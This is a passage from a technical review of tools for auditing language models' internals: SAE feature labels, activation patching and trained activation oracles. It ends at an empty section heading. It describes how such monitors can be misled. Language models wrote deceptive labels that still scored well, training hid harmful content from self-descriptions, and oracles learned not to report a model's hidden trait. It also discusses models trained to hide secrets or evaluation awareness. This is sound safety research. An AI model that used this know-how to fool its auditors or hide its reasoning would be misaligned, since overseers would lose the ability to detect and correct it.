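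A good average score doesn't show that the SAE found something the subject model had learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, the labels scored about as well as those for trained models. The random models' features tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. High averages may therefore come largely from simple features, and they are poor evidence that labels for abstract features such as deception are accurate.

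All these tests concern the texts that activate a feature. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words to do with reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. Its label scored only 0.6 on detection. They propose a separate test, intervention scoring, in which researchers change the feature's strength and check whether the label matches the change in what the model writes. This test is more relevant to an auditor who wants to know what a model is pursuing.

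### How accurate labels are now

The early labels were poor. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* later found high error rates even among the labels GPT-4 was most confident in. For SAE features, which are easier to label than neurons, Paulo and colleagues reported median scores of 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, compared with 0.51 for randomly assigned labels.

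Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, added a harder test. Besides checking whether a label predicts activation on held-out texts (predictive accuracy), they had a model write new texts from the label and checked whether these activated the feature (generative accuracy). They compared labels written in one pass from the top examples, as on Neuronpedia, with labels from their own system, which tests and revises its guesses. The ranges cover four layers of each model:

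| Subject model | One pass, predictive | One pass, generative | SAGE, predictive | SAGE, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.52–0.67 | 0.12–0.57 | 0.68–0.80 | 0.52–0.77 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.64–0.68 | 0.09–0.25 | 0.65–0.72 | 0.23–0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.64–0.70 | 0.28–0.75 | 0.67–0.83 | 0.56–0.97 |

The predictive scores of the one-pass labels look tolerable, but in most layers fewer than a third of attempts to activate a feature using its label succeeded. Some of these failures may not be due to the label, since Tian and colleagues found that a feature can also fail to respond to texts that should activate it. Han and colleagues sampled only ten features per layer, so the individual numbers are rough.

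The broadest recent estimate comes from *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Three researchers used the paper's system to assess all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B, each labelled by three different language models. They judged 45% to 51% of the features to be well explained. Most of the rest were noisy: they were active on a mixture of texts with no common pattern, so no label could have been right. These percentages are uncertain because each researcher gave a final verdict by hand on only about a hundred features, and a classifier extended these judgements, not very accurately, to the others.

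Kim and colleagues also tried sorting the features by automatic measures alone, mainly the label scores. They tested this rule on a reference set of 233 features, which one author judged with help from a language model. The rule classified 58% of the noisy features as well explained. An auditor who kept only features with good scores would have kept many with meaningless labels.

### The labeller as an interested party

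A labeller may be dishonest as well as careless. A developer that labels its own model's features before an outside audit has an incentive to choose harmless descriptions, like the bank in Bordt and colleagues' example. A language model might also prefer harmless descriptions if it believed that the features were its own. In *Deceptive Automated Interpretability*, Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín (2025) found that language models asked to label features could mislead an overseeing model with labels that scored like the reference labels, so a good score is no evidence that the labeller was honest.

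An accidental labeling error can do the same damage as a deliberate one. Jones (2024), an evaluation cited by Lermen and colleagues, found that a feature labeled "Portuguese events" in a public SAE was relevant to cyberattacks, and that removing it made the model less capable of them. An auditor who searched the labels for hacking would have missed this feature.

### Independent labellers

One protection is to use different models to write and test the labels. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two models from different developers, Qwen and Mistral, each write labels and test the other's. This is stricter than the common practice of using one model for both jobs, as Paulo and colleagues did. Kim and colleagues instead compare labels from their three models and treat agreement as a sign of reliability.

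Agreement is weaker evidence when the labellers have seen similar examples, because they tend to miss the same things. Agreement can also distort human judgement. In Kim and colleagues' study, one researcher read the models' shared description, "missing", before reading the texts. The researcher searched for that idea, found few matches and rejected the labels, but later noticed that phrases such as "citation omitted" expressed it. The two researchers who read the texts first made no such errors, and Kim and colleagues recommend that order.

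A labeller that sees no example texts would avoid the bias those texts introduce. Neuronpedia's developers, in a collaboration with Anthropic, passed the directions of SAE features to an NLA verbalizer, which normally receives activations. It sometimes wrote reasonable labels that matched the feature's top texts. The developers call the experiment unscientific and say they don't know why it works. The verbalizer is also hardly an independent labeller, since it begins as a copy of the subject model. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a language model to label feature directions, and with a small adapter that model could also label the features of other models. That would let an auditor use a labeller unrelated to the subject model.

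Neuronpedia's developers also used NLAs to score existing labels. When they used the reconstructor to turn a label into a vector and compared that vector with the feature's direction, the scores were almost always very low. Comparing the label with the verbalizer's description worked somewhat better, but this measures only whether the two descriptions agree, and they would agree very well if both omitted a harmful use.

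### Counterexamples and unseen texts

Counterexamples test a label where it is most likely to fail. OpenAI found that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its labels based on the results. Han and colleagues' system works similarly. For one Qwen3-4B feature, the one-pass label described negative contractions ending in "n't". The system wrote sentences with "won't" and "don't", which did not activate the feature, so it narrowed the label to "can't". *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) keeps several competing labels during such tests and reports all of them if the evidence supports them equally. This is safer for an auditor than a single label because a possible harmful meaning stays visible until evidence rules it out.

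McCann proposes choosing the counterexamples from similar features. The scoring model receives the label and two texts, one that activates only the labelled feature and one that activates only a close neighbour. It must pick the text that activates the labelled feature. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. In the phishing example, comparison with a neighbouring feature for ordinary business emails would expose the harmless label. McCann has not yet run the test, which would take about 32 times as many queries as detection.

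Testing labels on texts the labeller has not seen is standard, but new texts from the same collection can have the same gaps. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend using several collections. The right texts also depend on what the label describes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a feature for a grammatical contrast should keep tracking it when the words change, while a feature for a particular word need not. The shifts under rewording described in the previous section therefore count against only some labels.

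For harmful content, the auditor probably has to supply the texts herself. One of the researchers in Kim and colleagues' study asked for a way to type in a text and see whether a feature responded. An auditor can compare responses to texts about the harm with responses to harmless texts on the same subjects, and so find the features that respond to the harm before she reads any labels. She can also find bad labels this way, such as "Portuguese events" on a feature that responds to the harm.

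## Patching activations into explanation prompts

In patching, a language model describes each activation by continuing a prompt, so the method doesn't need labels written in advance. But the model will continue the prompt fluently even when the activation doesn't contain the answer.

### Two runs of a model

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, gave the method its general form, which has four steps:

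1. Run the subject model M on a source text S and record the activation h at position i and layer ℓ.
2. Apply a mapping f to h. Usually f leaves the vector unchanged, but it can also translate between the activations of two different models.
3. Run a model M* on a target prompt T, which contains a placeholder such as "x" at position i*, as far as layer ℓ*.
4. Replace the placeholder's activation at that layer with f(h), then let M* finish the run and continue the text.

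If h* stands for an activation in the second run, the replacement is

h*(i*, ℓ*) ← f(h(i, ℓ))

M and M* are often the same model. The second run has no access to S, so any information from S must arrive through h. However, the layers after ℓ* can add information. If h represents only the country France and the target prompt is "The capital of x is", the model may still write "Paris". Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the later layers can decode information from h, not that h stores it.

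In one of their examples, the source text is "Diana, Princess of Wales" and the model is Vicuna 13B. The activation comes from the last token of the name. The target prompt lists three names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Country in the Middle East", and ends with "x". The researchers inserted the activation at the same layer it came from and let the model supply the missing description:

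| Layer | Description |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | "Country in the United Kingdom" |
| 3 | "Country in Europe" |
| 4 | "Title held by female sovereigns in their own right or by queens consort" |
| 5 | "Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales (and later King)" |
| 6 | Diana herself, with her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles |

The early descriptions may well be accurate, since at layer 2 the model has apparently not yet combined "Wales" with the words before it. But an auditor who read only that layer would think the text was about a country, and the description's style would give her no reason to doubt it.

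*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) introduced a narrower version at about the same time, in which a model always describes its own activations. The target prompt is a request to summarize a message, followed by the start of a reply, "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". Five copies of the placeholder take the place of the message, and the researchers fill all five with the same activation at layer 3, whichever layer it came from. They tested this on LLaMA-2-70B-Chat with stories from a text game, asking which of two states an object was in. The answers were right about 60% to 80% of the time, similar to the accuracy of a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

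### Layer, position and placeholder

Both the layer an activation comes from and the layer it is inserted into affect the result. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues extracted facts about named entities from GPT-J, they had the most success when both layers were in the early to middle range. They suggest that late-layer activations are less useful because they have shifted towards predicting the next token. Chen and colleagues likewise found that accuracy was generally higher when they inserted the activation before layer 20.

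Inserting an activation at a late layer causes a further problem, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues call placeholder contamination. The layers before ℓ* have already processed the "x", and the model can still draw on those earlier activations when it writes the description. For "Paris Hilton", the descriptions went from a kind of pasta to the hotel chain and then, by layer 6, to the right person. From layer 7 onwards, the model described the "x" instead, for example as a "Placeholder for a variable or concept". An auditor would recognise that as a failure, but a partly contaminated description could be harder to spot.

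The choice of position also matters. If a harmful aim becomes clear only at the end of a request, an activation from the middle can't reveal it, however good the explanation prompt is.

### Scale and wording

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) note in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that the length of activation vectors varies considerably across models, positions and fine-tuned versions. Plain patching inserts a vector without changing its length. In most current models, each layer rescales its input before processing it, so the length makes little difference to the next layer. It matters more in later layers because each layer adds its output to the vector, and these additions barely change a very long vector but can outweigh a very short one.

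No study appears to have measured how the accuracy of patching varies with the length of the inserted vector alone, but related methods suggest that length could matter. Karvonen and colleagues scaled each inserted vector to the length of the placeholder's own activation, so that vectors from different sources needed no separate calibration. They compared their oracles with an auditing tool that combines Patchscopes with steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change what it writes. The tool's developers tuned the steering strength over about 100 runs, and the tool worked best when the model was nearly incoherent. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that a model's ability to detect a concept injected into its activations depends on the layer and strength of the injection.

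Researchers can also train the mapping f. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) does this while leaving the model unchanged. A trained mapping can correct the scale, but the method then depends on the mapping's training examples.

The wording of the target prompt limits what a description can include. For example, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses SelfIE as an untrained baseline, with a prompt that is a request for the meaning of a word, where the vector replaces the word. This wording suits an SAE feature that represents a single concept. If the subject model were planning to mislead its grader, the same prompt might produce only a definition of "grader".

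Models also sometimes don't follow the prompt. In the text-game test, Chen and colleagues asked for one of two answers, but the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 gave something else 27% of the time, the 13-billion version 18%, and the 70-billion version 4%. Once the researchers excluded these replies, the smaller models were about as accurate as the largest, so their activations did contain the information.

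Some prompts are less fragile. Ghandeharioun and colleagues predicted a model's next token using a prompt made of random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself. Changing the tokens made little difference, especially in the upper layers. But Karvonen and colleagues found that untrained models scored near chance on yes-or-no questions about a text, which they attribute to the prompt format rather than a basic inability. So a poor result from one prompt is weak evidence that the activation lacks the content.

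### When the usual answer wins

Even with a suitable layer and prompt, a model may give the most familiar description of an object instead of the one in the source text. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sentences about objects in unusual colours, such as purple broccoli. The activation for "broccoli" was inserted into a prompt that asked whether the colour of x was green or purple. The model often answered "green", although the broccoli in the source text was purple.

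To check that familiarity was the cause, one experiment compared objects for which the model had a strong colour preference with objects for which it had none. Across four models, patching was 12% to 28% less faithful for the objects with a strong preference (19% on average). This is worrying for auditors because harmful behaviour is often an unusual element in a routine task. When a model cheats on a programming exercise, most of what it does is what any model would do, and the usual description of that is harmless.

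Chen and colleagues offer a way to separate what the activation contributes from what the model adds. For each word of a description, they compute a relevancy score:

score = P(word | prompt, earlier words, activation) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

In the description "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", "Mount Everest" should score high because the model would be unlikely to write it without the activation. The word "attraction" should score near zero if "popular tourist" makes it likely even without the activation.

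This score would probably not catch the broccoli error. An unfilled "x" has no usual colour, so inserting the activation for "broccoli" makes "green" more likely, but only because the activation identifies the vegetable. The wrong word therefore gets a high score.

Gong and colleagues use a better comparison for this case. They run the target prompt again with the ordinary word "broccoli" in place of the placeholder, which shows what the model would say without the context. They then adjust the model's raw scores for each possible answer:

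adjusted score = (1 + α) · patched score − α · unpatched score

In an invented example, green scores 3 and purple 2.5 with patching, while green scores 4 and purple 1 with the plain word. With α = 1, the adjusted scores are 2 for green and 4 for purple, so the answer changes to purple. The method improved faithfulness by up to 33% in relative terms. However, this measure counts only how often the model names the less usual colour, which was always correct. A method that called every broccoli purple would get a perfect score, so an auditor would also need to know how often the correction makes the model name an unusual colour when the usual one is correct.

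*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* instead generates candidate descriptions and then scores each against the activation. Being a likely continuation does not raise a phrase's final score.

The risk is greater when the model writing the description knows things that the subject model doesn't. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) taught a copy of Llama 3.1 8B facts about invented people and had it describe activations from a version that had never learned them. Patching produced the taught answer 24% to 50% of the time, depending on the kind of fact. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, but none could have reflected the subject model's knowledge.

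### Accuracy against trained decoders

Ghandeharioun and colleagues found patching significantly more accurate than linear probes on six of twelve tasks and significantly less accurate on one. On naming companies' chief executives, patching scored 48% and the probe 5%. However, some of the probes had very few training examples, and patching counted as correct if the answer appeared at any target layer.

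It does less well against decoders trained to answer questions about activations, which the next section covers. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues compared the two on facts about named entities, and Karvonen and colleagues compared them on invented biographies and on models fine-tuned to give harmful advice:

| Task | Patching | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Entity facts, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.64 |
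| Entity facts, Ministral 8B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Invented biographies, three open models | about 0.05 | about 0.14 |
| Identifying the harmful advice, score out of 5 | 2 (with steering) | 2 |

The scores for entity facts flatter patching. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues inserted each activation at every layer in turn and accepted a correct answer from any of them, while the trained decoder had one attempt. An auditor who doesn't know the answer can't pick out the right description in this way. When the researchers used one source layer and one target layer, patching averaged only about 0.1 for Llama, while the trained decoder still averaged about 0.6. The decoder had an advantage of its own, since it received the activations of every token in the text and patching received only one. (A model given just the text scored 0.64 for Llama, so this task can't show whether either method reveals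 more than the text does.)

### Patching under pressure

No published study appears to have tested whether someone can deliberately make patching produce misleading explanations. The closest evidence comes from three experiments that Chen and colleagues ran for other purposes.

One experiment applied SelfIE to a prompt containing a string designed to stop the model refusing harmful requests. According to SelfIE's descriptions, the model took the string's exclamation marks as a sign of urgency and later inferred that the user was in crisis. The string's designers targeted the model's refusals, not its descriptions, so the experiment provides little evidence about the descriptions' robustness. A language model could also have written this plausible explanation with little information from the activation.

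In another experiment, researchers edited one layer so that the decoder described the activation for a question about an incendiary weapon as "The user is asking for a drink". The edited model also treated the weapon as a drink when it answered related questions. The description was harmless because the edit had changed how the model represented the weapon, not because it had fooled the decoder.

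The third experiment trained a layer directly on SelfIE's output, with a penalty whenever an evaluator found harmful material in a description. After eight updates, such material had mostly disappeared from the descriptions. The string that had drawn harmful answers to 89% of 388 requests now drew them for 4%, and the model still answered 96% of the factual questions it had got right before. The model's behaviour changed so much that the training evidently did more than hide content from SelfIE. But a model can refuse to use knowledge it still has, and only a test such as a fresh probe could show whether the harmful content had left the activations.

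Judging from the mechanism, the trainer of the subject model has more influence over wrong descriptions here than with SAE labels. If M and M* are the same model, fine-tuning changes both the activations and the model that describes them, and a model trained to avoid a subject may also avoid it in descriptions. A subject model that recognised the explanation prompt could also, in principle, answer it dishonestly. A tester can check for both problems by inserting the same activations into a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning. If only the older copy mentions the harmful content, the newer model's descriptions are suspect. The two models must be closely related, because patching from Llama into Ministral was right at most 14% of the time, even with a trained mapping.

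Whoever writes the input can change the activation but not the target prompt. Gong and colleagues' results suggest that the danger is greatest when harmful content appears in a setting that usually has an innocent description. A tester could measure how often a fresh probe detects harmful content that the description omits, and compare the rates in ordinary and unusual settings.

Plain patching has no decoder training data to corrupt or feature labels to rewrite, but the person who sets it up can influence the descriptions to a comparable degree by choosing the prompt and layers. If every example in the target prompt is a harmless encyclopedia entry, the model is likely to write another one. In a 32-layer model, that person can also choose among 1,024 combinations of source and target layer for each token. To prevent them from choosing a setup because it gives favourable descriptions, an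 independent tester can select the prompt and layers using activations whose content she already knows, and fix both before anyone sees a description from the model under audit.

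## Decoders trained to answer questions about activations

In patching, a model describes activations without being trained to read them. Developers can instead train a language model on many activations paired with questions whose answers they know. The trained decoder recovers more than patching does, but training also gives it unwanted tendencies. Two recent studies suggest that one is failing to report exactly what was hidden in the model whose activations it was trained on.

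### From LatentQA to activation oracles

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) named the task and built 16,732 training items for it. In a typical item, a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) assigns a language model a character, such as a pirate. The decoder, a copy of the same model, receives activations from the conversation and learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Some items leave out the system prompt's own activations so that the decoder can't just repeat the instruction.

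Karvonen and colleagues kept this dataset and added two more tasks. One turns seven existing classification datasets into yes-or-no questions about a text. In the other, the oracle receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and must write up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. Any text can supply examples for this second task, but the task also directly rewards text inversion. All the activations came from the original model, not from fine-tuned versions, and were taken at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth.

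Training changes only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a copy of the subject model. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this took ten hours on one high-end processor, so an auditor could feasibly train several oracles.

The auditor's prompt contains a layer number, some placeholders and a question:

Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

Each of the first two question marks holds the place of one activation.

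### What the injection rule discards

Let v be the activation that the auditor wants to read, and let h be the activation that the oracle has computed for the placeholder by the end of its second layer. Karvonen and colleagues replace h with

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Pan and colleagues had put v in place of h, but when Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the activations grew excessively during training.

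Dividing v by its length leaves only its direction, so making v ten times longer does not change what the oracle writes. The injected part always has the same length as the placeholder's own activation. When the two are at right angles, as unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions nearly are, h′ lies at 45 degrees to each, so the placeholder contributes as much to the oracle's input as the activation under audit. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes a stronger injection, among other changes, which suggests that the audited activation's share may be too small.

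An oracle can still respond to the relative sizes of an activation's components, because they affect its direction. Suppose an activation has a harmful component of length 1 and an unrelated component of length 2 at right angles to it. After rescaling, the harmful component has length 0.45. If the unrelated component grows to 10, the harmful one shrinks to 0.10 in the oracle's input, although its size in the subject model has not changed. A linear probe applied to the raw activation would give the same reading both times. A probe can therefore find content that an oracle omits only because rescaling shrank it. This difference may matter less than it seems, because the subject model's own layers also rescale their inputs, so a component that is small in the oracle's input is probably small in theirs too.

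The rule has a larger effect when the auditor supplies the difference between two models' activations, a common way to look for what fine-tuning changed. The oracle receives a small difference at the same strength as a large one. This can make a subtle change readable, but it also amplifies noise, and the oracle's input doesn't show whether the original difference was negligible. An auditor who wants to know the size of a change has to measure it before the injection.

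### What oracles have uncovered

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models with three kinds of secret. In Taboo, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. The oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method, on models that followed instructions hidden in an encoded string and never revealed them. It also beat the other methods that read internals on models that had learned to assume the user was of one gender and to deny knowing it.

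The oracles compare less favourably with methods that use only text. They matched or beat the best such method on two of the three kinds of secret but not on the third. One of these text-only methods has the subject model continue a user's message that begins "The secret is".

These scores also depend on choices an auditor would have to make without knowing the answers. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each test and reported the score for the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. When they trained decoders only on Pan and colleagues' data, the best learning rate (the size of each training step) gave 91% on the gender test and the second-best gave 65%.

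They also fine-tuned six models to give harmful advice on money, extreme sports or medicine. The oracle received activation differences and the question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" A language-model agent then used its answer to guess what the fine-tuning had done. As the previous section reported, this method scored 2 out of 5, the same as patching with steering. A score of 2 means the agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky finance. To score higher, the agent must notice that something is wrong with the model.

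A fooled decoder would produce similar answers, naming the subject but missing the problem. "The text is about investments" is true of a model that gives ruinous financial advice, but it sounds harmless. However, the oracle may have had little more to find, because Karvonen and colleagues had mixed ordinary conversations into the fine-tuning data and most of the models behaved normally outside their narrow subject.

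On the invented biographies from the previous section, an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, well above the 14% or so for the open models. The oracles may not be the only reason for the low scores. The fine-tuned models correctly answered open questions about the biographies more than 80% of the time but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so the facts may not be firmly present in the activations.

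### How the question pushes the answer

An auditor can ask the decoder an open question or make it choose between given answers. Open questions often produce little information. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. A forced choice always produces a definite answer, even when the activation doesn't support it.

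Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, measured how far an oracle's answers to a forced-choice question can be trusted. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test, and to avoid mentioning tests in its reasoning. The sign showed which prompts the model had taken for tests. They then gave the oracle activations from before the sign appeared and asked, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?"

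They asked with and without a prefix that forced one of the two answers, and with the options in either order. They also averaged over the two orders and used three depths, which made 18 ways of reading the oracle in total. They scored each by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that led to the sign ranks above one that did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The best of the 18 readings, a forced choice with "deployment" named first, had a median AUC of 0.632 across four sets of prompts. With the adapter switched off, the same question scored 0.362, and the best of the 18 scored 0.580. The oracle's training therefore improved the best score only slightly, if at all, even though Donnelly and colleagues chose the best reading after seeing the results.

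Answers that score well below 0.5 can still contain information. On the EvalAwareBench prompts, the untrained model scored 0.294. Reversing all its answers would have given 0.706, about the same as the trained oracle's 0.702. The adapter may have done little more on those prompts than reverse the untrained model's answers.

AUC also understates the effect of wording on an auditor who reads a single answer. Suppose that naming "deployment" first adds 2 points to that option's score for every activation. The ranking of the prompts stays the same, so the AUC does too. But if an activation would otherwise favour "evaluation" by 1 point, the oracle will answer "deployment", and the auditor will conclude that the model did not suspect a test when it behaved well. Asking the question with the options in both orders would reveal the problem.

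Like the oracle, the best of ten linear probes performed poorly, with a median AUC of 0.661, so the activations may have contained little evidence of what the model would later conclude. The section sign is also an imperfect label, because it appeared mostly on exam-like questions and less often on harmful requests that the original model had explicitly flagged as possible tests.

### Answers about vectors that no text produced

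Oracles also answer confidently about vectors that did not come from a subject model processing text. In a short, informal experiment with Gemma 2 9B and its published oracle, a researcher ran an automated search for vectors that would make the oracle give a chosen answer. The search succeeded for several concepts, and the oracle gave some of the chosen answers with a probability above 99%.

Many of them were related to the concept. When the researcher added the vector for birds to the subject model's activations and asked for five animals, the model listed five birds. Other vectors had less consistent effects. One for flattery worked in roughly 30% of attempts. Another led the oracle to answer that the user was a man, but it moved the subject model's suggestions for wedding clothes towards menswear only when the researcher subtracted it.

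The most troubling vector also made the oracle answer "bird", but the subject model kept listing dogs, cats and elephants. Adding the vector more strongly eventually made the model incoherent, but it still didn't mention birds. An oracle can therefore report a concept that has no visible effect on the model's behavior.

The researcher repeated the bird result three times but did not get it reliably for other concepts. The result is also a false alarm, whereas the concern is a decoder that misses something harmful. Nobody tested whether a vector could contain harmful content and still lead the decoder to give a confident, harmless answer. The researcher also passed the vectors straight to the oracle. In an audit, they would have to come from a run of the subject model, and nobody knows whether any prompt or fine-tuning could make a model produce them.

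### Oracles that learn not to report

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training a new oracle on the suspect model itself made the results worse. An auditor might have expected an improvement, since Karvonen and colleagues' oracles were trained without any activations from fine-tuned models.

They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. For each word, they trained two cooperative models, which gave hints, and two strict ones, which refused to reveal anything. One model of each pair learned only from Taboo data, and the other from an equal mixture of Taboo data and ordinary conversations. This gave 20 subject models. Bersia and Gaintseva then compared three kinds of oracle:

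- A base oracle learned from activations of the original Qwen3-8B.
- A matched oracle learned from a model with the same secret word as the one under test.
- A mismatched oracle learned from a model with a different secret word.

The training questions and procedure were the same for all three. At test time, the subject models gave hints, responded to demands for the word, recited neutral sentences, thought about the word silently or answered unrelated questions. The oracle received activations from these responses and the question "What is the secret word in this text?", which assumes there is a secret.

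For cooperative models trained only on Taboo data, the base oracle identified the exact word 94% of the time, the mismatched oracles 71% and the matched oracles 35%. When close associations such as "tree" for "leaf" also counted, the scores were 99%, 86% and 51%. Training an oracle on any Taboo model therefore reduced its accuracy, and training it on one with the same word reduced it far more. All the oracles did worse on strict models, and the differences between them were smaller.

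Bersia and Gaintseva also recorded how highly the secret word ranked among all the tokens that an oracle might write, as read from one of its late layers. These are the median ranks when cooperative models gave hints (lower is better):

| Secret word | Base oracle | Four mismatched oracles | Matched oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | 1 | 1 to 34 | 97 |
| flag | 1 | 1 to 13 | 247 |
| leaf | 3 | 15 to 367 | 8,788 |
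| moon | 1 | 1 to 29 | 267 |
| wave | 2 | 7 to 48 | 252 |

The matched oracle came last for every word. If the five fine-tuned oracles had differed only by chance, this would have happened about once in 3,000 tries. This suggests that the damage to each oracle was largely specific to one concept, although the oracles trained on book and flag models ranked leaf even lower than their own words.

Another test used a model with two secret words, leaf and moon. When the model gave hints, the base oracle assigned a probability of 0.060 to leaf and 0.320 to moon. The oracle trained on a leaf model assigned 0.011 to leaf and 0.239 to moon, while the oracle trained on a moon model assigned 0.069 to leaf and 0.143 to moon. Bersia and Gaintseva write that the moon-trained oracle gave moon a lower probability than leaf, but their figures show the opposite. Leaf was harder than moon for every oracle to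 read, so it is fairer to compare each trained oracle with the base oracle, and that comparison supports their conclusion.

The effect was smaller when the models had milder training that also included ordinary conversations. With oracles trained on these models, leaf fell only to 0.043 and moon to 0.262.

### Whether the word reached the oracle

Bersia and Gaintseva argue that when a matched oracle fails to report the secret word, information about the word still reaches it. A linear probe on the activations inside their fine-tuned oracles distinguished the five words with 93% accuracy, compared with 94% for the base oracle and 20% for guessing.

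This evidence is weaker than it looks because each word had its own set of fine-tuned models, so a probe could succeed by recognising the model rather than the word. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this problem with similar probes on the subject models. Those probes identified the secret word more than 98% of the time, even when the models were doing arithmetic or answering trivia. The base oracle could seldom recover the word in those cases.

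Bersia and Gaintseva switched off the adapter in one block of layers at a time while a matched oracle read its own subject model. Switching it off in layers 18 to 23, in the middle of the network, raised the probability of the secret word by a factor of 1.5 to 3. It is likely that some information about the word had reached the oracle and that the adapter in those layers had kept it out of the answer. Bersia and Gaintseva did not report whether this also raised the probability of other words, which would have suggested a more general effect.

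The matched oracles were often confident in their wrong answers, so an auditor could not count on hesitation as a warning.

### Missing the same behaviour in other models

Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found a similar blind spot with behaviours that are not secrets. They used two families of seven small models each, all based on OLMo-2-1B. One family had a preference for Italian food and the other a fixation on military submarines. The models within each family showed the behaviour equally often but had acquired it through different training methods.

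The experiment used three oracles, one trained on an Italian-food model, one on a submarine model and one on a neutral model. Each oracle described activations from both Italian-food and submarine models on everyday prompts, and a language model tried to identify the behaviour from these descriptions. The Italian-food oracle was consistently worse than the other two at revealing the preference for Italian food, even in models that had acquired it in a different way. It did not have this deficit on the submarine models, and the submarine oracle showed the reverse pattern.

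Fornasiere and colleagues also trained an oracle on each of a set of Taboo models based on Gemma 2 9B. These oracles, too, were much worse than a base oracle at recovering the secret word of the model they were trained on. They were also somewhat worse at recovering other secret words, in line with Bersia and Gaintseva's 71%.

Their explanation concerns what oracle training rewards. For a prompt p, they divide an activation roughly into two parts:

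h(p) = μ + δ(p)

The first part, μ, is the model's average activation, and δ(p) is what this particular prompt adds. Every training question is about the content of the prompt, so the oracle learns to use δ(p) and ignore μ. In a model that favours Italian food, activations have a third part, q(p), which represents the preference:

h(p) = μ + q(p) + δ(p)

q(p) is stronger for some prompts than others, but it is present throughout training and correct answers never mention it, so the oracle learns to ignore it too. An oracle trained on a neutral model doesn't encounter q(p) during training, so it doesn't learn to ignore it.

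### Rival explanations

The two studies used different subject models and somewhat different methods. Both found that an oracle is worse at reading a trait when the model it was trained on has the same trait, though the cause is less certain.

Alternatively, an oracle that starts as a copy of a model trained never to write "leaf" may avoid the word only because it inherited that training. This could explain the Taboo results of Fornasiere and colleagues, whose oracles did start from the Taboo models. It does not explain the results for their other two model families, because a model fixated on submarines does not avoid mentioning them. Bersia and Gaintseva's appendix describes adapters added to the unmodified Qwen3-8B, which would also rule out inheritance, but their main text describes the oracle as a copy of the subject model, so some doubt remains.

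It is also possible that the training lowers the probability of one word in every context. An oracle trained on thousands of examples from a leaf model, where "leaf" is almost never the right answer, might learn to avoid the word whatever the activation contains. An experimenter could check this by giving the oracle activations from the original model as it processes an ordinary passage about leaves. An oracle that had learned to ignore only a constant background should still answer "leaf". Neither study describes such a test.

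When an oracle receives activation differences, subtraction may already have removed most of the information about any behaviour that the reference model shares with the model under audit. But Fornasiere and colleagues found the same weakness when they used activations without subtraction, so subtraction cannot fully explain it.

The experiments also represent an extreme case, because the reference models showed their trait fully, all the models were small, and the traits were narrow and artificial. Bersia and Gaintseva trained each oracle once, and their appendix describes injecting activations at layer 18 without the rescaling that Karvonen and colleagues used. This does not affect comparisons among their own oracles, but the size of the effect might differ with the usual rescaling.

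This blind spot is dangerous for audits because it can arise by accident. A developer could train an oracle on its latest model, unaware that the model had already acquired an unwanted behaviour, and then use that oracle on every later version. Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that oracles are most reliable for behaviours introduced at an identifiable stage of fine-tuning, because the auditor can train the oracle on a version from before that stage. The auditor could also compare oracles trained on several versions, since the base and mismatched oracles often named the word that the matched one missed. But a behaviour that emerged during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text, might be present in every version available to the auditor, and all of the oracles could then miss it.

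## Natural language autoencoders: descriptions scored by reconstruction

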